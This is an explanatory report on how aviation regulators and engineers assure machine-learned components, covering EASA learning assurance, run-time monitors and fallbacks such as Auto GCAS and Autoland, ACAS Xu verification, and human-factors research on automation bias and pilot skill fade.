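The FAA and NASA have explored a broader way to organise that evidence, called the Overarching Properties. A developer argues that the specified behaviour is what people want (intent), that the system does it (correctness), and that anything else in the system causes no unacceptable harm (innocuity). The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. In ordinary software, engineers look for unwanted functions by finding code that traces to no requirement. This method doesn't work for a learned model when none of its individual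 weights traces to a requirement.

The difficulty also depends on what the network is for. One use the FAA wants to study is a network that quickly approximates the solution to an equation that takes too long to solve in flight. The equation is the requirement, so engineers can solve it on the ground and compare the answers with the network's at millions of points. For a network that recognises objects in images, they have no such equation and can only compare its outputs with labels that people have given to examples.

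If a language model writes the spoiler code, the result is still code that people can read, trace to requirements and test. The FAA holds companies responsible for their products however they create them. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes considering how much people rely on the tool. The tool may need no approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the developer should have to qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk.

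### Learning assurance for a runway detector

EASA replaces the missing evidence with *learning assurance*, which is planned evidence that a machine-learned component's data, training and performance meet its requirements. The agency set it out in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. In the second issue (2024), EASA tried parts of the guidance on practical cases, including a visual landing system it studied with the company Daedalean. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, running down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA draws it as a W because developers verify the trained model, convert it into flight software, and verify it again.

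Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera and a neural network to find the runway during an approach and show the pilots whether they are lined up with it. The pilots have other instruments, so engineers grade misleading guidance as a major failure condition, which means level C and a target of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The example and its figures are invented, but the steps follow EASA's approach.

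The developers first define the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the network is designed and approved to work. They might choose daylight approaches to paved runways at least 1,000 metres long, in visibility of at least five kilometres and without snow. They also need to state how common each condition, such as a low sun, will be. Every exclusion adds a requirement, so if the domain excludes snow, the pilots or another system must recognise snow and stop using the guidance.

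The developers derive requirements for the data from the domain. Suppose they collect 100,000 images, with low sun in 3 per cent and a wet runway in 10 per cent. If the two occur independently, about 300 images will show both. A camera taking ten pictures a second would produce that many in half a minute of a single approach, so the requirement should specify the number of separate approaches and runways as well as the number of images. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA says that organisations will also have to trace where their data came from, control its quality and label it where necessary. A mislabelled runway amounts to a wrong requirement, so the developers might have two people label each image separately and a third settle any disagreement.

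EASA also requires the data used for training, for choosing between models and for the final test to be independent. If developers split the images at random, consecutive frames from one landing could end up in both the training and test sets, and the network would score well on images nearly identical to those it was trained on. Splitting the data by runway avoids this.

During training, the developers choose how complex the model should be. A model that is too simple makes mistakes everywhere, while one that is too flexible learns accidental features of the training images, such as the hangars beside a particular runway. The developers record the data, settings and software versions so that they can explain how they built the approved model and reproduce it if necessary.

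They then test for *generalisation*, which is how well the network performs on data it has not seen. Suppose it misplaces the runway in 1 per cent of 3,750 test images. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a margin to add to the measured error rate for 95 per cent confidence:

margin = √(ln 20 ÷ 2n), where n is the number of independent samples

If all 3,750 images are independent, the margin is 2 percentage points, and the true error rate is probably no higher than 3 per cent. But if the images come from 50 runways, with 75 of each, the developers may have only 50 independent samples. The margin is then about 17 points, so the true rate could be as high as 18 per cent. The formula is cautious, and the developers could justify a smaller margin by showing that errors vary little from one runway to another. More pictures of the same 50 runways would not reduce the margin much.

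EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports findings from the MLEAP research project that divide robustness into two parts. The trained model is robust if a little blur, dirt on the lens or a small change in brightness does not move the runway on the display by much. For the learning algorithm to be robust, a network retrained without one airport's data should behave much like the original. A large change would suggest that the approved model's good score was partly luck.

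Next, the developers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which may store each weight with less precision. With eight bits, a weight between −1 and 1 has 256 possible values about 0.008 apart, so rounding can change it by up to 0.004. One such change has little effect, but a network may contain millions of weights, so the developers repeat the performance tests on the converted model. DO-178C still applies to the code around the model.

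Finally, the developers have to test the complete system against its target. Showing a failure rate no higher than 10⁻⁵ per approach with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 approaches without a failure. If 100 aircraft each made eight approaches a day with the guidance recorded but hidden from the pilots, this would take just over a year. The same fleet would need more than 10,000 years to show that the system met the target for a catastrophic failure condition. The evidence applies only to the version of the network tested. If the developers retrain it halfway through, they must start counting again or justify carrying over the earlier results.

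Once the system is in service, its cameras will age, and an airport may repaint its markings or build a taxiway that resembles a runway. EASA's proposals therefore require organisations to choose measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations and keep records. In this example, the airline could compare the network's estimate with the aircraft's satellite position after every landing. The network is not allowed to learn from those landings by itself. Developers can use the recordings to train a new version on the ground, but they must assure each version before release. The FAA points out that this limits how often they can update the network.

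The process is only as good as the list of conditions it starts from. If nobody thinks of a field of solar panels that looks like wet tarmac, no data requirement will cover it, and every later step can still succeed. Hazard assessment has the same weakness, but the developers of a learned component must also foresee what the world will look like to a camera, which makes their list much longer. It is also unclear how much good learning assurance reduces failures in service, as it is even with assurance for ordinary software.

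### Binding rules and proposals

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the EU has a complete set of binding rules for approving machine-learned components in aircraft. The general safety rules apply to these components as they do to any other equipment, and regulators mostly write the detailed conditions for each project individually.

| Document | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
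| 14 CFR 25.1309, the US rule on aircraft systems | Rewritten August 2024 | Binding |
| Special conditions for a particular design | Set project by project | Binding for that design |
| EU AI Act, Article 108 | 2024 | Binding on those who write EU aviation rules |
| FAA roadmap | July 2024 | Plan |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposal |
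| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Proposed guidance |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Due 31 December 2026 | Draft of a voluntary standard |

FAA regulations require equipment to perform its intended function safely, whatever the technology. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA expected these regulations to be adequate for "learned" AI, meaning a model that stays fixed once it is in service, but considered the existing software guidance inadequate. It planned to negotiate an issue paper with each applicant, turn the lessons into position papers in early 2026, and eventually write advisory circulars, for which it gave no date. It thought international methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. For "learning" AI, which continues to change in service, it expected research to take more than three years.

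The FAA wants developers to gain experience where less is at stake. It suggests that level D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system that could cause a loss of control, because a falling drone endangers fewer people than a falling airliner. An FAA research report published in June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The research ended in September 2024, so the recommendation is weak evidence of which standards and processes were still missing at publication.

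The EU's AI Act applies its requirements for high-risk AI to aircraft indirectly, through aviation rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, lists the few articles of the Act that apply to high-risk AI in products such as aircraft. One of these is Article 108. As adopted in 2024, it changed the EU's main aviation law so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's high-risk requirements. These cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. The 2026 amendment also allows EU countries to permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products under a plan agreed with the national authority.

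EASA is drafting rules for AI in aviation in stages. The plan in its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* starts with a general framework and ends with changes to 17 regulations or sets of rules, from aircraft design to ground handling. That framework, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI. EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would connect the framework to existing aviation regulations. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for each domain. By 2023, EASA was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

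EASA deliberately limited its first proposal. It told Halldale that it would initially cap how critical an AI system could be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone regulation site, the proposal excludes any system whose failure could be catastrophic, as well as AI tools that check other systems but are not independently checked by humans.

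Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper extends its scope to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules. EASA (2026) also uses it to explore advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August 2026. The paper is still guidance, and its wider scope does not mean that EASA is ready to approve such systems.

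EASA calls its whole programme "AI trustworthiness" and includes fairness and other ethical questions, while the FAA avoids speaking of trust in AI and considers ethical questions only when they affect safety. For example, the FAA would expect a system that monitors pilots' health to work for pilots of every ethnicity, because the system would otherwise fail to do its job for some of them.

The industry standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to give both regulators a common method. It places the trained model and its data processing inside a boundary called a *machine learning constituent*. Ordinary requirements apply down to that boundary, and learning assurance applies inside it. The 2025 draft covers only models trained on labelled examples and then frozen, and only up to level C. The committee says the limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. It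 also happens to fall near the point where testing a complete system becomes impractical, as the runway example shows.

Even at level C, a learned component could in principle take part in a critical task alongside a conventional one, because ARP4754B allows a level C function to share responsibility for preventing a catastrophe with an independent level A function. The manufacturer would have to show that the two components were independent and that the conventional one was good enough.

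### What commenters dispute

SAE and EUROCAE formed the committee in 2019, but the standard is still unpublished. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. Publication was due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, now gives 31 December. The draft leaves out human factors and information security, for which separate reports are in preparation. A study of reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

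The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, has objected to parts of the regulators' approach. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It wants AI to meet the same standards as other aircraft systems and to be traceable throughout its life. EASA agrees that AI must not lower the level of safety, but it accepts different evidence and asks for as much explanation as the situation requires. The disagreement is partly about what "traceable" means. EASA's proposals go a long way towards providing complete records of data, versions and outputs. But if the ECA means an explanation for every step of the processing, large neural networks could not meet that requirement, and its position would exclude them from safety-critical systems altogether.

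The ECA also objects to giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical situations. It takes a similar position with the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), which argues that AI must support pilots and not replace them. EASA's framework, however, allows systems to make some decisions under human oversight. Better learning assurance would not settle this dispute, since someone could accept that a network meets its target and still want a pilot to make the decision.

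Access to data may be the more practical obstacle. Monitoring a learned component in service requires recordings of real flights, and pilots generate many of them. The ECA wants this data used only with pilots' collective consent, only for the system that regulators originally certified, and never to punish pilots. It also wants pilots compensated if the data has commercial value. A manufacturer could probably monitor its runway detector under those terms, but it might not be able to use the same recordings to train its next product.

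## Monitors and fallbacks that act during flight

Learning assurance aims to show, before a network flies, that it works well enough. Engineers add *run-time assurance* because they assume the network will still sometimes be wrong. A trusted monitor switches control from the complex function to a simpler fallback when the aircraft reaches a set limit.

The idea predates today's neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name "Simplex architecture" to a 1998 paper about upgrading control systems safely. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha summed up the approach as "using simplicity to control complexity". The monitor needs data on what the aircraft is doing, but not on how the complex function reached its decisions. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, this means that checking the monitor gets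 no harder as the complex function grows, and engineers need not repeat the check when that function changes. They also warn against relying on a monitor to compensate for a function that nobody has reason to trust. If a simple controller could do the whole job, engineers should use it alone, because a monitor adds parts that can fail.

### What the ASTM standard asks for

ASTM International, an American standards body, published standard F3269 for drones in 2017 and widened it to other aircraft systems in 2021. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, presents run-time assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", the kind of evidence that DO-178C requires. Nagarajan and colleagues, including an FAA software specialist and the Boeing engineer who chaired the working group, explained the new edition while members were still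 voting on it.

The monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet the development assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If that is level A, the manufacturer still has to do level A work, but on much less software. It can then use a neural network, or a car component whose source code it cannot obtain, and update either later with less new certification work.

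The standard also requires a monitor that can detect the complex function's misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe, under all conditions in which the function operates. If a drone's network can fly it at 30 metres per second but the fallback can control it only up to 25, the manufacturer must build a better fallback or forbid the higher speeds.

A fallback can be as crude as ending the flight. The system on a cargo drone studied by the German Aerospace Center does this if the drone leaves its permitted area, before it can reach a populated one. The drone may be lost, but people on the ground are safe. Another example in the standard is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. A conventional fallback takes over if the autopilot attempts something unsafe, and the pilot can disconnect both.

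### Switching before it is too late

A monitor that acts only once the aircraft is in danger usually acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time. They call a state safe only if the available controls can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at *v* metres per second. The fallback takes one second to detect the problem and level the wings, during which the descent continues at the same rate. It then pulls up, slowing the descent by 20 metres per second every second. The designers add a 30-metre buffer for errors in the terrain map. The monitor must act no lower than:

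trigger height = (v × 1) + v² ÷ (2 × 20) + 30

| Descent rate | Delay | Pull-up | Buffer | Trigger height | Clearance if the pull-up is a quarter weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 30 m | 23 m | 30 m | 83 m | 23 m |
| 60 m/s | 60 m | 90 m | 30 m | 180 m | None |
| 120 m/s | 120 m | 360 m | 30 m | 510 m | Hits the ground |

These figures are invented, but the squared term comes from the same physics as Hobbs and colleagues' example. Doubling the descent rate quadruples the height needed for the pull-up, so a monitor that always acted at 180 metres would be far too late in the fastest dive. The last column shows what happens if the designers overestimate the fallback, perhaps because the aircraft is heavier than they assumed. A buffer of more than 120 metres would cover the fastest case, but at 30 metres per second the monitor would then take control above 170 metres, when the pilot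 might be flying low on purpose.

The designers must also decide when the monitor should return control. If it does so as soon as the aircraft is within limits, a faulty function may immediately put the aircraft into another dive, and control will pass back and forth. One solution is to continue the recovery until the aircraft meets a separate condition for release.

### Auto GCAS and the cost of a false alarm

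The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on American F-16 fighters in autumn 2014, applies the same architecture to a human pilot. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5g, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path would hit the terrain, allowing for buffers, the system flies the roll and pull-up itself.

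The system's designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second, and preventing collisions third. To avoid doing harm, the system stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when equipment it depends on has failed. If it stayed active during a navigation fault, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. To avoid interfering, it stays inactive during landings, and pilots can turn it off or select smaller buffers for low flying.

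The order makes sense because a system that pilots have switched off cannot prevent crashes. Suppose a version that intervenes early would prevent 95 per cent of crashes, but pilots switch it off on a third of flights. A version that waits longer prevents 85 per cent, and pilots leave it on. If the danger is the same on every flight, the early version prevents only about 63 per cent of crashes overall.

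In 1995, researchers studied how long the system should wait before acting. They had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The pilots then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still succeed, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

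In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice warned of the altitude, and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The save shows that the system can work when warnings cannot, but measuring how much it reduces the risk would also require knowing how many crashes it failed to prevent and how often pilots flew with it off.

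Studies that Hobbs and colleagues summarise found that pilots liked the manoeuvre because it matched their training. Test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98 per cent reliable, and the off switch also increased trust. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. These findings support the designers' priorities, but pilots' opinions of the system are only indirect evidence of how they used it.

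### What the ACAS Xu proofs cover

Collision avoidance is also a safeguard of last resort, so building a collision avoidance system from neural networks puts learned components in the part of the aircraft's control system that is supposed to be trusted. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises turns to avoid other traffic. Its design used a very large lookup table, which researchers proposed compressing into neural networks. Those networks became a standard test for methods of proving properties of neural networks.

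There are 45 networks, each with 300 neurons. According to *UR4NNV* (2024), each takes five numbers that describe the encounter and chooses among five possible advisories. Researchers check the networks against ten properties, each of which defines a range of inputs and the outputs allowed within it. For example, a property might forbid a network from reporting that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof covers every combination of inputs in the range, which testing cannot do. Proofs can be slow even for networks this small. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), an exact check of one property ran out of time on three networks.

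These properties concern one decision at a time, but avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. A network that alternated every second between advising a left turn and a right turn would satisfy a rule that it must always advise a turn, but the aircraft would fly almost straight.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed an approximation of the whole loop, working backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flew straight. Even with these favourable assumptions, they found the compressed prototype unsafe. This shows that a component can have many proven properties and still fail at its main purpose, although the result applies to an early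 version and not to every later ACAS Xu design.

### Autoland's first emergency

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that can fly and land an aircraft without human help, flew it to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely. A workshop had added Autoland to the 1984 aircraft that February, according to King Air Magazine. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that Garmin had confirmed this was Autoland's first use outside tests and demonstrations.

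Early reports suggested that the pilots were incapacitated. The FAA, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the system "was activated", without specifying how. The operator later said that both pilots had remained conscious and capable, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane but Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reported that they had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged. This account comes from the operator and the press. In the days after the landing, the NTSB was still deciding whether the event met its criteria for an investigation.

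The landing is good evidence that Autoland can finish a real flight in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that Autoland can do so when everyone aboard is unconscious, because two capable pilots could have intervened if the system made a mistake. The crew's choice also shows that people may use a fallback in situations other than the one that best justifies it. The operator approved of the choice, praising the pilots' "exceptional judgment" in a statement quoted in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025).

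Autoland also fits the Simplex idea less closely, because that idea relies on a simple fallback. A 5g pull-up is much simpler than what a fighter pilot does, but a system that replaces the crew until the aircraft has landed cannot be very simple. Confidence in Autoland therefore has to come from developing and certifying it thoroughly.

### Trusting the guards instead of the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, turn this engineering practice into a general argument. They argue that testing alone is not enough for critical systems, so engineers must also understand how a component works and how it fails, and nobody understands large learned models that well. Developers should therefore treat the AI as an untrusted black box and trust simpler "guards" around it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering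 Approach*, describe the choice as one between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and consider aligning opaque models intractable.

Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, outlines a statistical reason to expect this to work. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and careful development leaves a 1-in-1,000 chance that the monitor contains any fault at all. If the fallback always works and a faulty monitor catches nothing, the expected rate of uncaught errors is:

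10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

Engineers can multiply the probability that the AI makes a dangerous error by the probability that the monitor has a fault. This works because a monitor without faults catches every dangerous error, whatever its cause, which isn't true of a second version of the same program. It holds only if the monitor's requirements correctly define "dangerous" and its sensors accurately measure what is happening.

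A geofence comes close to meeting both conditions because its boundary is a line on a map and the monitor needs only a reliable position. Monitoring a car on the road is much harder. Rushby thinks that monitors would "surely" have prevented three fatal crashes of partly automated cars, including one in which a Tesla did not see a truck crossing its path and another in which an Uber test car did not see a woman crossing with a bicycle. But a monitor would have had to see the truck and the woman when the main system did not. Rushby suggests that it could use simpler methods, since it only has to detect an obstacle, not decide how to drive. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such a monitor may itself need AI, preferably of a different kind from the main system. Using two models reduces reliance on either one, but engineers would still be relying partly on a component they do not fully understand,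 and both models may miss the same thing.

Even an accurate monitor may check the wrong requirement. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing methods mostly prevent immediate dangers such as collisions. A vehicle can avoid every obstacle and still accept a command that leaves it without enough energy to finish its journey. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correct behaviour is hard to specify and check for general-purpose language-model agents. They also note that ordinary software can check some solutions that only AI could produce. Their argument is strongest for those tasks and much weaker for tasks where people can recognise a good answer only when they see it.

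A crude fallback makes false alarms dangerous as well as annoying. Suppose a monitor prevents one accident every 100,000 hours but activates unnecessarily once every 1,000 hours. It will make 100 unnecessary interventions for each accident it prevents. If one in 50 of these interventions causes an accident, the monitor causes two accidents for each one it prevents. A car can usually stop and a helicopter can land, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, and it can stay in a safe holding pattern only until its fuel runs out.

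Sometimes no safe fallback exists. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 228 people on board. In Rushby's view there was then "no truly safe way to fly". Pilots are supposed to hold pitch and thrust steady, and Rushby argues that automation could do the same or better instead of disconnecting. Under ASTM's coverage rule, manufacturers are not to operate where they have no fallback, but nobody had chosen to fly without reliable airspeed readings. Rushby acknowledges that such a last-resort function falls outside standard certification concepts. Designers might use it as an excuse for weak normal systems, and it might activate by mistake on a healthy aircraft.

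## How automation changes the work of pilots and controllers

When an autopilot reaches a situation it cannot handle, it usually disconnects and leaves the pilots to fly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people are badly placed to take over at that moment. The paper is mainly about industrial plants but draws some examples from flight decks.

### The hardest tasks and the least practice

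Bainbridge describes designers who consider operators unreliable and try to remove them. The designers automate what they can, which may leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks. Usually the operator has to monitor the automation and take over if it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may overcorrect like a beginner. Something has probably gone wrong by the time operators take over, so they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing, and learning this takes time they don't have in an emergency. In manually run plants, according to Bainbridge, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

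Monitoring automation is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than its operators, they can check only whether each decision looks acceptable.

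Bainbridge's final irony is that operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they get the least practice. An aircraft in flight has to stay under control when its automation fails, whereas an industrial plant can sometimes shut itself down. The paper bases its argument on studies of other kinds of work rather than measurements of pilots, but researchers have since tested several parts of it.

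### Losing track of the traffic

*Situation awareness* is a person's knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A controller who works out by hand whether two aircraft will conflict has to check their routes, speeds and altitudes, and remembers some of this information. If a computer resolves conflicts, the controller has less reason to check, and so knows less about the traffic when the computer misses a conflict.

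Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half the students, the automation only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided what to do. For the other half, it resolved conflicts by itself. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30. The two groups caught about the same proportion of these, but students with the more capable automation took 12.1 seconds longer. In that time, an aircraft at 510 knots flies 1.7 nautical miles, about a third of the five-mile separation the students had to maintain.

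The students were not controllers, and their automation failed far more often than a real system should. A rarer failure might be harder to catch, since people would have less reason to expect it. The result agrees with an earlier meta-analysis, which found that more automation improved routine performance but made recovery from failures worse. The evidence on who is most at risk is weaker. An earlier experiment by the same group linked growing trust in the automation to slower recovery, but the new experiment did not reproduce that link.

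Much of the evidence on controllers comes from simulations because the systems being tested are not yet in use. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), no operational system automates controllers' decisions, despite five decades of research.

### A mode nobody noticed

An autopilot has several modes, and the same button or lever can have different effects in each. The mode can also change as a side effect of something else the pilot does. In *mode confusion*, a pilot believes the system is in one mode when it is in another, and takes actions suited to the wrong mode. A few letters on a display show the actual mode, but a pilot who already feels sure of the mode may not read them.

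On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the pilot selected a mode to descend faster, but the Boeing 777 was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally manages engine power, into HOLD mode, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. All three later told investigators they had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and maintain the approach speed.

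At 500 feet the airspeed was 137 knots, correct for the approach, but it was falling and the engines were still at idle. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but did not try to climb away until below 100 feet. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died. The automation had worked as designed, and the NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the approach. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had inadequately described a complicated system, which made a mode error more likely.

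Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found signs of a related weakness when they asked 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots to abandon a landing and climb away in a simulator. When the pilots steered by hand with the autothrottle on and a display telling them how to steer, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with two of 32 when they flew without any of these aids. They may have controlled speed worse with partial automation than with none because they did not fully understand what the autothrottle would do without the autopilot.

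### Relying on advice too much or too little

*Automation bias* is over-reliance on automated advice. People use an automated aid as a shortcut and stop looking for other evidence. They make *omission errors* when they miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and *commission errors* when they follow its advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

The psychologist Linda Skitka worked on the subject with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that told them when to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

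| Average result per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to 88 ordinary events | 72 | 83 |
| Events missed, of six that the aid did not report | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| False instructions followed, of six | Not applicable | 3.9 |

Students with the aid got 89 out of 100 events right overall, compared with 84 for students without it, so a developer who measured only average performance would have recommended the aid. But students with the aid missed far more of the events that it failed to report, and most airlines want a pilot on board partly to catch those events.

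Professional pilots can also rely too much on automation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots who were used to electronic displays. Making pilots formally accountable for their performance made no significant difference, but those who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. In simulated flights described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Caution may explain part of this, because shutting down a healthy engine is much less dangerous than ignoring a real fire.

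The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. But it is not universal. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public identified aircraft with AI advice. Automation bias occurred in 9.0 per cent of one group's results and 3.9 per cent of the other's, and both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice. Skitka's students may have followed bad advice so much more often partly because they were steering at the same time. The aircraft study also did not measure omission errors.

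People under-rely on automation for several reasons. They learn to ignore an aid that gives false alarms, and checking its advice can take more effort than doing the task without it. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. People may also not want to give up control. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

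Experienced controllers have shown similar reluctance. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) gave 11 experts and 10 students computer-generated solutions to conflicts between aircraft. One display showed only the solution, and the other added a coloured map of safe and unsafe alternatives. The experts were less willing than the students to use the tool with either display. In interviews, they worried about losing control and said the algorithm did not capture how they balance delays across several flights.

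The map appeared to reduce mental workload, as measured by brain activity, and to make participants more willing to use the tool, although both effects were barely statistically significant. The experts still said they preferred the plain display, because the map could clutter the screen and hide critical information. Some controllers, especially students, began to doubt their own solutions when the computer's differed. The study did not test whether the map helped participants reject bad solutions, so it cannot show that explanations make controllers safer.

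### Which flying skills fade

Casner and colleagues also tested which skills pilots lose. Their 16 volunteers averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand, but only two said they ever practised with all the automation off.

The 16 pilots had kept most of their manual flying skills. Flying without automation, they occasionally strayed from an assigned speed or altitude, but rarely by enough to matter. They had much more difficulty navigating without the flight computer, when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

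The researchers then switched off the system that announces faults, without telling the pilots, and made some instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 said something was wrong, but only 11 looked at the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. Pilots who said they practised such failures in their airline's training did no better.

A 1971 study found a similar difference between manual and mental skills in people who had learned to fly on instruments and then stopped for four months. Well-practised movements become nearly automatic and last for years, but remembering a procedure or working out a position depends on frequent use. Automation takes over both kinds of task, though pilots could keep their mental skills fresh by following what the computer does. Many apparently let their minds wander instead. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated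 to the flight made more navigation errors, and differences in how often they reported such thoughts explained about 30 per cent of the variation in errors.

This correlation comes from 16 people, and the researchers had no earlier test scores to compare with, so automation may not have caused all the weaknesses they found. The copilot, a working 747 pilot helping the researchers, gave no advice, which made the tasks harder than on a real flight.

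In 2013, a joint working group of the FAA and the industry had published a much broader review of how pilots use automation to manage an aircraft's path. It drew on accident investigations, pilots' reports and observers' records of ordinary flights. The group found that pilots still confused modes and made mistakes in programming flight computers, sometimes relied too heavily on automation, and were sometimes reluctant to take over from it. It also found weaknesses in manual flying.

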